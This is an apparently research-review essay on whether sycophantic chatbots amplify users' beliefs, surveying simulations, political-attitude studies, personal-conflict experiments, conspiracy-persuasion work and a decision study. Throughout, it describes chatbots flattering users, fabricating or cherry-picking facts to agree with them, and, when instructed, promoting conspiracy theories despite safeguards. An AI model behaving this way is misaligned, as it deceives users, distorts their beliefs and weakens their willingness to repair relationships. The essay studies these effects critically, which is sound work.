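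Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations. Their user wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
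2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts. Each fact supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports on one of the facts. With probability π it behaves sycophantically and says whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if it has to make this up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

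In the first simulations, the user is naive and assumes that the chatbot always reports a random true fact. Each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favor of the side it supports, because 3/5 divided by 2/5 is 1.5. She passes 99% confidence once the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by 12. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds.

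Under the model's settings, fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot (π = 0) should end in a catastrophic spiral. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1. A fully sycophantic chatbot's replies contain no information about the world, so users become certain of whichever view they happened to voice early on, which is false for half of them and true for the other half. A chatbot that made up reports at random also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero. Responding to the user's opinion therefore does more harm than false statements alone.

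This is Slater's runaway phase, and it ends only at certainty. The twentieth agreeable report multiplies the odds by as much as the first. Confidence would level off sooner in real users who treated repeated agreement as nothing new.

Chandra and colleagues then tested a chatbot that may state only facts but can choose which of the two facts to report. Catastrophic spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.1. True statements can mislead in this model because, when the user voices the false view, the chatbot can honestly support her if at least one of the two facts points that way. The probability of this is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic chatbot therefore pushes a user who has drifted towards the falsehood and keeps voicing it further in that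 direction more often than it pulls her back.

The share of reports supporting the falsehood is 0.40 + 0.24π, so most reports support the truth unless π is above about 0.42. Below that, a spiral needs some bad luck. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70% for real models, based on a 2025 test that used medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths report that the same test found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but a change from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%. It is unclear which figure corresponds better to π, and newer models may differ from both.

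### Users who know about the flattery

The second remedy in the simulations was to tell the user the chatbot's strategy, leaving her unsure only of π, which she estimates as the conversation proceeds. Catastrophic spirals became far rarer. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* notes that the chart's axis reaches only 1.5% for informed users, compared with 60% for naive users. The rate was still significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It declined at higher values because constant flattery is easy to detect. When the chatbot was also restricted to facts, the rate stayed above the baseline from π = 0.2 and was higher than with a chatbot that fabricates. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to users having more trouble detecting selective truths than inventions.

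Probability theory guarantees that these rates are low. A reasoner who starts at even odds and has correct assumptions about her source can wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about 1 case in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. The alarming rates come from users who reason perfectly from a false assumption, although the paper's title mentions ideal Bayesians.

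An informed user may avoid delusion without learning the truth. If the chatbot is highly sycophantic, she discounts what it says and stays near 50%. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) added a second person who talks to the user afterwards. Informed users almost never became deluded, while about 45% of naive users did at a high rate of sycophancy. Yet informed users passed on 85% to 95% as much distortion as naive users did. Distortion here is the distance between what the second person believes and what they would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot, so a user who has learned nothing also distorts the second person's view, because she has no truth to pass on. The result therefore does not mean that informed users spread nearly as many false beliefs as naive ones.

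### Whether people correct for selected evidence

In both arguments, amplification depends on users misjudging how the chatbot chose its evidence or being unable to correct for it fully. Even moderate suspicion would remove most of the effect in the number example. If the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot picked a sequence to fit her guess, that sequence multiplies the odds she gives her guess by about 1.9 instead of 20. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents a rival model in which users discount the flattery they expect.

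*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) directly tested whether people make this kind of correction. Participants were paid to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this procedure and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

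In one task the first number was 150. People who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110, while 50 and 90 stayed hidden. The four visible numbers average 130, but anyone who remembers the procedure can infer that both hidden numbers are below 100, and so probably around 70. Including them lowers the best estimate to 110. Participants answered 119 on average, while a comparison group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number answered 110. Over all eight tasks, people's answers were roughly halfway between the correct answer and the average of the visible numbers.

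This average combines two kinds of people, as around 60% of participants usually either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Telling participants the right answers after each round did not help, but reminding them to think about the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half. Many of them could evidently make the correction once it occurred to them. Enke's participants also had an advantage over chatbot users because they knew the exact selection rule, which chatbot users have to guess.

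*The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes experiments in which learners drew different conclusions from identical examples, depending on whether a knowledgeable or a naive person had picked them. This sensitivity to how examples are chosen may not protect chatbot users. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a knowledgeable teacher would expect its examples to show the full range of a rule. If every example fitted the narrow rule, that person would have more reason to accept it.

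So far, warnings about real chatbots have changed users' opinions of the chatbot more than its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, they trusted the chatbot slightly less and rated it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They felt only 0.08 standard deviations less right about the conflict, which could be chance, and were not reliably more willing to make amends. The study cannot rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Still, these users behaved much less like Chandra and colleagues'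 informed user than one might hope from the warning's wording. Enke's reminder may have worked better because it directed people to the missing evidence, while the banner only described the chatbot, though a personal quarrel also differs from a sum in many other ways.

### What people know from elsewhere

Both arguments also leave out what a user could learn outside the conversation. People don't have long-held opinions about a hidden number rule, and the user in Chandra and colleagues' model has no source except the chatbot. Their model can still be used to estimate how much outside information would matter. If each report counts as one step towards the falsehood or the truth, a fully sycophantic chatbot that fabricates moves a user who voices the false view one step towards it every round. An independent outside fact moves her 0.2 steps towards the truth on average, since it supports the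 truth 60% of the time and the falsehood 40%. She would therefore need more than five such facts per reply to reverse the drift. If the chatbot may only state facts, it moves her an average of 0.28 steps towards the falsehood, and two outside facts per reply are enough to reverse that. Restricting a chatbot to facts could therefore protect people with other sources much better than the simulations suggest.

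Prior knowledge helps too. A user who starts out 90% sure of the truth needs a surplus of 17 misleading reports, instead of 12, to become 99% sure of the falsehood. She also voices the true view most of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot will usually strengthen her belief in it.

These calculations assume that outside facts are independent and that users do not favor agreeable ones. Hart and colleagues found a two-to-one preference for congenial reading, which gives reason to doubt the second assumption. The first fails if a user's friends have formed their views with the same chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves that when people and an AI system pass beliefs back and forth and unknowingly count the same evidence twice, a false belief can become permanent if they trust each other enough. In its example with 101 participants, they trust each other enough if they discount each other's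 stated beliefs by a factor of less than ten.

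## Single conversations about politics and personal disputes

People who discuss gun control or a family quarrel with a chatbot usually know much more about the subject than anyone can know about a hidden number rule, because they have heard the opposing arguments before or were there when the quarrel started. Several experiments have tested whether one short conversation still moves them further towards the side they began on. Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to agree or disagree, so they show how a chatbot can affect people's views. Only a few groups of participants talked to a default chatbot, which had no such instructions.

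### Agreeing, disagreeing and default chatbots

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of political experiments, three studies with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes each one in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default chatbot. A second group discussed it with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and a third with one instructed to question their views and open them up to other perspectives. The control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

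The pets conversation is a good control because it accounts for regression to the mean and for any effect of answering the same questions twice or chatting with the same program for a few minutes. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from what the chatbot said about gun control or how it said it.

The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal health care. The third had 1,183 participants, used Claude and Gemini as well as GPT-5, and left out the default chatbot.

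Compared with the control group, the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). The agreeing chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These shifts are small, although they followed a single brief conversation about issues on which most Americans settled their views long ago.

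The default version of GPT-4o did not significantly increase attitude extremity compared with the control group, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. This is the most relevant result for everyday use, because few people instruct a chatbot to validate their politics. The default chatbot may still have had a small effect. Even the openly agreeing chatbot added less than 3 points, and an experiment of this size could easily miss an effect half as large. But the result is evidence against the idea that an ordinary chatbot pushes the two sides of a political argument far apart in one conversation.

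Attitude extremity is a misleading measure of amplification only when people cross the midpoint of the scale. The agreeing chatbot gave people no reason to cross it, so its effect of 2.68 points can reasonably count as amplification. The measure may understate how far the disagreeing chatbot moved people, because some of them may have crossed the midpoint.

The agreeing chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. An agreeable conversation about immigration gives people no evidence of how empathetic they are compared with others, so this looks like a response to flattery. Most people already rate themselves above average, so the result is also a case of amplification. However, Rathje and colleagues measured it minutes after the conversation, when a good mood could have produced it.

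Participants saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. When they had a choice, they also preferred to talk to an agreeing chatbot. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found that people did not notice the bias of slanted chatbots that agreed with them.

### Facts and validation

A sycophantic answer usually both praises the user's view and supplies reasons for holding it. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the two. They instructed some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots to provide facts, and the others only to validate or challenge the person.

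When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing one. There was no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drive the effect on attitudes, and that people enjoy these conversations mainly because they feel validated.

This fits the number-rule experiment, in which praise had little effect and the choice of examples caused most of the harm. It also fits Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which a chatbot could mislead a user by making only true statements. Removing the compliments from a chatbot's answers would probably make it less pleasant to use but not much less one-sided.

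The comparison is limited because it sets agreeing chatbots against disagreeing ones. The gap between them could mean that supporting facts strengthened users' views (amplification), that opposing facts weakened them (moderation), or both. Both probably contributed, since the other experiments in the series found effects in both directions compared with the control group. Validation alone may also have a small effect that the experiment could not detect.

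### An experiment that found only weakening

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, reached a different conclusion. The researchers recorded their plans and predictions before collecting data, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results later. Participants stated their views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The researchers then instructed GPT-4 to strengthen those views, weaken them, or talk about something non-political.

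Conversations meant to weaken people's views reduced their confidence, and the reduction was still present up to 21 days later. Conversations in which the chatbot agreed with people to strengthen their views had no detectable effect, which is hard to reconcile with a 4-point rise in certainty.

*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, a later conference abstract by Sevi and Mekik, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail and with a softer claim. The conversations lasted three rounds, and participants reported their confidence immediately afterwards and again 10 to 21 days later. 1,293 adults took part in both waves. GPT-4 lowered confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and did so "more reliably" than it raised it. If 1,968 is the number who started, about a third did not come back, so the evidence for a lasting effect is somewhat weaker than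 the evidence for an immediate one.

Both research teams conclude that a chatbot told to challenge people makes them less sure. They differ only on what happens when a chatbot agrees with people, and several differences between the experiments could explain why.

| | Rathje and colleagues | Sevi and Mekik |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | GPT-4 |
| Instruction to the agreeing chatbot | Validate and affirm the person's view | Strengthen or reinforce the person's view |
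| Topics | Gun control, abortion, immigration, health care | World affairs, economy, housing, immigration, social and environmental issues |
| Measures | Attitude extremity and certainty | Confidence |
| Effect of agreement | Extremity +2.68, certainty +4.04 | No clear effect on confidence |

The teams' different measures explain little of the disagreement between their findings. One team's result on extremity is compatible with the other's null result on confidence, since a person can move towards the end of a scale without feeling surer. But certainty and confidence are nearly the same thing, and the teams' findings on those differ.

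GPT-4 is the oldest of these models and may argue less well, but that can't fully explain the result, because its objections lowered people's confidence by 4 points. For its age to explain the result, GPT-4 would have to be worse at supporting views than at attacking them. This could happen if, for instance, it supported views with familiar points that people had already taken into account, while its objections were new to them.

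A ceiling effect is a more ordinary possibility. Someone who is already 100% confident can become less confident but not more. Suppose half the participants start at 100 and the rest at 80, and a chatbot can shift anyone by 4 points if the scale has room. Trying to weaken confidence would then lower the average by 4 points, while trying to strengthen it would raise the average by only 2. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group contains 656 people (a third of 1,968), a standard significance test would detect the 4-point fall about 95% of the time, but the 2-point rise less than half the time. The experiment could therefore appear to show that chatbots weaken confidence but don't strengthen it, even if both influences were equally strong.

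Many people should also start near the top of the scale on gun control and abortion, yet Rathje and colleagues still found increases. A ceiling therefore explains the conflict only if the people who talked to GPT-4 started closer to the top of their scale, or if their scale was less sensitive near the top. Researchers could check this by separately analyzing participants who began with middling confidence. If agreement strengthened their views and left everyone else's unchanged, the two sets of results would be consistent.

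The instructions differed too. "Validate and affirm" tells a chatbot to side with the person, while a chatbot trying to strengthen someone's view might raise objections in order to answer them, reminding the person that they exist. On issues such as housing, where many people hold loosely formed opinions, even policy details that support a person's view could make the subject seem more complicated. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

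The control conversation may also have hidden an effect. According to the earlier abstract it was non-political, but Sevi and Mekik write that GPT-4 would "neutrally engage with participants' views". If people in the control group spent three rounds explaining their political opinions to GPT-4, that alone might have made them more confident, and comparing the groups would then not reveal a similar rise in the agreeing group.

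Chatbots that agree with users probably strengthen their political views a little. Rathje and colleagues found this with more than one model and topic, and a null result from one older model is compatible with a small effect. It is less clear that chatbots can strengthen political views as easily as they can weaken them.

Disagreement from a chatbot may not weaken everyone's views. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a particular political standpoint. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, and people with moderate views who were open to other arguments seemed easiest to convince. Some people with more extreme views appeared to become more committed to them when the chatbot disagreed. If so, the chatbot amplified their views by opposing them, not by flattering them. However, this observation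 comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, and in the larger experiments disagreement weakened people's views on average.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Default chatbots seem to behave differently when the subject is personal. Developers have reasons to keep chatbots out of arguments about abortion, but someone who asks whether they were unfair to their sister expects an opinion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the opinions of 11 models with human judgements. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer versions.

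The researchers used three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a newspaper-style columnist or a popular reply from Reddit. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. All of these posts had received a verdict against the writer. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as lying about having sent documents. Another language model then sorted the replies by whether they approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

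The best-known finding is that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", where the 49 is a difference in percentage points. On the advice questions, people approved in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models did so in about 87% on average. The gap is 48 points, so the models approved more than twice as often. A 49% relative increase would have put them at only 58%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* therefore understated the difference when it told readers that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm their point of view.

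Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) applies the figure to the advice questions and the Reddit posts together. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for the forum. The gaps of 48 percentage points on the advice questions and 51 on the Reddit posts average 49 over all 5,027 items. A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts because the forum's rate was zero.

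The percentages also leave out most of the replies. Human annotators could reliably tell clear approval from clear disapproval, but they often disagreed about whether a reply was neutral or approved only by implication, so Cheng and colleagues dropped both categories from the main analysis. Their 2025 preprint of the paper lists the counts for the advice questions, which are enough to calculate the rates for all replies.

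| Replies to advice questions | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly approve | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly disapprove | 19% | 3% |
| Neutral or only implicitly approving | 68% | 72% |

Counted this way, the models approve about twice as often as people do and disapprove about a sixth as often. Much of the 48-point gap therefore comes from the models criticising less. A user is unlikely to notice this, because most answers look neutral and nothing in them shows that criticism is missing.

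The Reddit result should be read with more caution. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have sided with the writer half the time. And since the forum had ruled against every writer in the set, any mistake a model made counted as sycophancy. When the models could answer freely, they endorsed the writer in 56% of the replies that took a clear position. Including posts where the forum had sided with the writer would show whether models lean towards the user or just predict Reddit's verdicts poorly.

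The comparison with people has limits. Columnists and popular Reddit replies may be harsher than the friend someone would otherwise have asked, and there was no human comparison for the harmful statements. When the models took a clear position on those statements, they approved 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 approved 57% of the time, but only 8% of its replies took a clear position.

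### Advice about real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such approval affects people, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined that they were the writer in one of four Reddit conflicts, such as one in which the writer had shared news of a pregnancy at Christmas, weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. They then read a reply that said the writer was either in the right or in the wrong. In the first experiment, half of the participants got a warm, chatty version of the reply. In the second, half were told that a person had written it.

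The third experiment used participants' own conflicts. The researchers screened out more than half of the people they recruited, keeping those who had been in a situation very similar to one of four everyday disputes, such as leaving a sibling off a party invitation. The remaining 800 discussed their conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other. Both versions were polite and empathetic.

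Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between the approving and disapproving versions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
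| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives. People remember a conflict they lived through and have probably talked to others about it, but they have little to go on besides the chatbot's reply when they imagine a stranger's Christmas. The experiments also differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if outside knowledge limits a chatbot's influence.

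A warm tone did not change how much a reply influenced people's judgement. Neither did the label, although participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The letters are a more concrete measure than a rating, although nobody sent them.

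The approving chatbot brought up how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving version did so far more often. This resembles the role of one-sided facts in the political experiments, because users who hear only their own side get less information that might change their minds.

All of these effects are differences between approval and disapproval. There was no group without a chatbot, no group with a default chatbot, and no rating of how far people felt in the right before the conversation. In the live experiment, that rating averaged about 5.2 out of 7 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If it would have been 5.2 anyway, approval had no effect and disapproval lowered it by a point; if it would have been 4.2, disapproval had no effect and approval raised it by a point.

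In the political experiments, users of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots ended up about 5 points apart in attitude extremity, and the agreeing chatbots accounted for a little over half of that gap. If the gap in personal disputes split the same way, approval would have added roughly half a point to people's sense of being in the right. This is only a guess, because personal disputes may work quite differently from gun control.

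Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot would not have been a suitable comparison. A group that spent the same time on something else would have avoided this problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes such a group in its study of decisions that people had not yet made.

The approving version does resemble real products. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the experiment and let each write the next reply without special instructions, both endorsed the user at rates close to those of the approving version. No ordinary chatbot resembles the disapproving version, so the experiment is best read as comparing something like a 2025 chatbot with an unusually stern critic. The result for repair could be different in everyday use, because neither version was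 allowed to suggest an action unless the user asked about it, whereas a default chatbot might well propose an apology or offer to draft one.

It is also uncertain how much of this is amplification. An approving chatbot persuades users in their own favour, pushing them towards "I was right" whatever they thought beforehand. This amplifies the view of someone who already felt sure of being right, but moves someone who felt guilty away from their initial view. Guilt is common in conflicts like these, and separating the two cases would have required asking participants before the conversation how right they felt.

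The effects appeared across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI. People who rated the adviser as more objective showed larger effects, but they rated it after reading the advice, so agreeing with the advice may have made the adviser seem more objective.

Participants rated the approving chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more. In the live experiment, they also said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale. A spiral in Slater's model requires a strengthened leaning to lead to more use, and this result supports that step, though an intention to return is weaker evidence than returning. Testing whether such effects build up requires longer studies, such as the three-week experiment in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*.

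### How far instructions set the direction

Research on conspiracy theories shows most clearly that a chatbot's effect on beliefs depends heavily on its instructions. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue against the theory, then responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average compared with a control group that discussed an unrelated subject, and was still lower two months later.

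These people stated their belief and their reasons at the start, which a sycophantic chatbot could have used to flatter them. Instructing the chatbot to argue against the theory was enough to make it use that information to challenge the belief instead, because the chatbot could see from it which claims it had to answer.

A later paper by Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, tested whether a chatbot could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The standard version gave similar results, so the safeguards did little to prevent it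 from promoting a false theory. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more favourably than the one that debunked it.

Neither result is amplification. Everyone in the 2024 experiment leaned towards belief, so it shows that a chatbot can move believers against their leaning, but it doesn't show how the same conversation would affect sceptics. People in the later experiments were undecided and had little leaning to amplify. A chatbot would amplify people's leanings only if it argued for the theory with believers and against it with sceptics. A chatbot that tends to agree with the user might do this.

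Instructions can also produce convergence in politics. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) used chatbots to persuade representative samples of Americans on the war in Ukraine and on immigration policy. Polarisation fell in both preregistered experiments. In the first, it fell by 20 percentage points and the effect lasted for a month. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2 or 3 points in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, but it suggests that a chatbot with a persuasive goal can bring opposing sides together more than a chatbot that simply agrees with users pushes them apart.

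However, the instructions did not entirely determine which way beliefs moved. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much less able to raise belief in conspiracy theories. Most conspiracy theories are false, so a chatbot that has to be accurate soon runs out of arguments for them. The same rule would help less with gun control or a quarrel between siblings, where each side usually has enough true statements to fill a conversation.

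## Thirty decisions made with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested whether a chatbot pushes people further towards a choice they already favour. Unlike the experiments on personal conflicts, theirs included both a default chatbot and a group that decided without one. They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty. Participants decided, for example, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much money to send to a stranger, and how much the government should spend on curing a disease. Most of the decisions could change the participant's own pay or someone else's.

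The tasks come from *Behavioral Attenuation*, an earlier project by Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2024), so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick only tasks that suited a particular result.

### One decision from start to finish

In one task, a participant belongs to a group of three strangers. Each has $3 and secretly decides how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 20%, and the three then split it equally. A dollar put into the fund therefore returns $1.20 to the group but only 40 cents to the person who contributed it.

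Participants answered two questions about the rules and then said whether they leaned towards "not contributing much" or "contributing a significant amount". A random third went straight to the decision. The others first talked to a default chatbot or a more sycophantic version. Both versions ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and were instructed to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic version was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

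Each conversation opened with a message the researchers had written, which described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit it but left it unchanged in 86% of conversations. They chatted for up to four minutes and then chose an amount.

One participant who leaned towards contributing little told the default chatbot that they would normally give at least half but doubted it was worth the risk. The chatbot suggested 40 to 50% as a compromise. It also explained that the participant would earn the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did. The participant put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning put in nothing after talking to the more sycophantic version, which called their bad experiences with other people's generosity "a valuable guide" and offered no argument for contributing.

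These two conversations illustrate how the chatbots differ but cannot show what either one changed, because nobody knows what the two people would have contributed on their own. Conlon and Schwardmann compared averages to estimate the chatbots' effects.

### The divergence measure

In this study, divergence is the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned opposite ways. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people who lean towards a large contribution put in $2.00 on average and people who lean towards a small one put in $0.80, a gap of $1.20. If the averages with a chatbot are $1.90 and $0.95, the gap is $0.95, so choices have converged by $0.25.

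The change in the gap is E₊ − E₋, where E₊ and E₋ are the chatbot's average effects on the two sides. Here E₊ is −10 cents and E₋ is +15 cents, so the change is −25 cents. Amplification is half of this change, or −12.5 cents. Persuasion, the shift that both sides share, is (−10 + 15)/2, or 2.5 cents towards contributing.

Conlon and Schwardmann divided each choice by the standard deviation of the control group's choices in the same task so that they could combine thirty tasks with different units.

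### Slanted advice and converging choices

The researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up in the thirty tasks and had another language model check which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. This model's judgements matched those of human assistants 79% of the time, slightly more often than the assistants matched each other. The default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. On average, it also agreed with users more than it disagreed in every task, and flattered them more than it criticised them.

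| | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on choices of people leaning up (SD) | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Effect on choices of people leaning down (SD) | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between their choices (SD) | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Amplification, half of that change (SD) | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Change in the gap between their confidence (SD) | −0.07 | +0.12 |

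"Up" means towards the higher number on the scale, such as a larger contribution. Without a chatbot, the two sides' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The default chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, by moving each side roughly a tenth of a standard deviation away from its initial leaning. It produced practically no shift in a direction common to both sides.

The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence (p < 0.001) but did not push choices significantly further apart than in the control group (p = 0.34). The estimate makes a divergence of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely.

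The pattern was different for confidence in the initial leaning, which the more sycophantic chatbot amplified slightly and the default chatbot did not. The researchers asked people how sure they were that the best choice lay above a certain point on the scale. Among people who had talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap between those on opposite sides was 0.12 standard deviations wider than among people who had not chatted. This resembles the rise in political certainty that Rathje and colleagues found with agreeing chatbots.

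The headline figure of 0.22 probably overstates the convergence somewhat. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as voting or not voting. If almost everyone who leans towards voting does vote, any confusion the chatbot causes can only lower that share, and the two sides will seem to converge. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's certainty about them, the convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which was still clearly different from zero.

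The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these were at least marginally significant (p < 0.10). Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed marginally significant divergence. With thirty tests at this threshold, chance alone would typically produce one or two such results in each direction, so the coffee result is weak evidence of divergence, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten results towards convergence.

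Convergence did not differ significantly between types of task, but this does not show that it occurred in every type. In tasks with a moral side, such as sharing money, the estimate was −0.07, with a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.07. The default chatbot may therefore have had no effect on those tasks, or even a slight amplifying one.

### What experts expected

Most specialists did not expect this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices diverge. The experiment found convergence of 0.13 standard deviations on the measure used in the survey, and only 10% of the researchers expected convergence at least that large.

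Most of the experts who predicted convergence thought that obvious flattery would backfire and make people reconsider. In that case, more sycophancy should have produced more convergence, which the experiment contradicts. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that choices would converge and that sycophancy would reduce convergence.

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have led respondents toward the wrong answer, because a question about sycophancy came immediately before the question about its effect. The errors were also modest. The 110 experts who made forecasts for individual tasks predicted an average divergence of 0.08 standard deviations.

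### A model of users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect a chatbot to flatter them, subtract the flattery and keep the information. In their model, a chatbot has an honest estimate of the best choice, s, and shifts it by an amount β towards the user's leaning. The user expects a shift of b and corrects for it. She then gives the corrected advice a weight w and her own initial view a weight of 1 − w. If two users start out a distance D apart, the chatbot changes the gap between them by

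w × [2(β − b) − D].

If users correctly expect how much the chatbot will flatter them, β equals b and the change is −wD. Both users move towards the same honest estimate, so their choices converge however sycophantic the chatbot is. Their choices can diverge only if the chatbot flatters them more than they expect.

Suppose two people each have $1,000. One would invest $600 in the stock fund and the other $400, and the chatbot's honest estimate is $500. Each person gives the chatbot's advice a weight of 0.2.

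| Flattery added | Flattery expected | Final choices | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $580 and $420 | −$40 |
| $180 | $100 | $596 and $404 | −$8 |
| $100 | $0 | $600 and $400 | $0 |
| $180 | $0 | $616 and $384 | +$32 |

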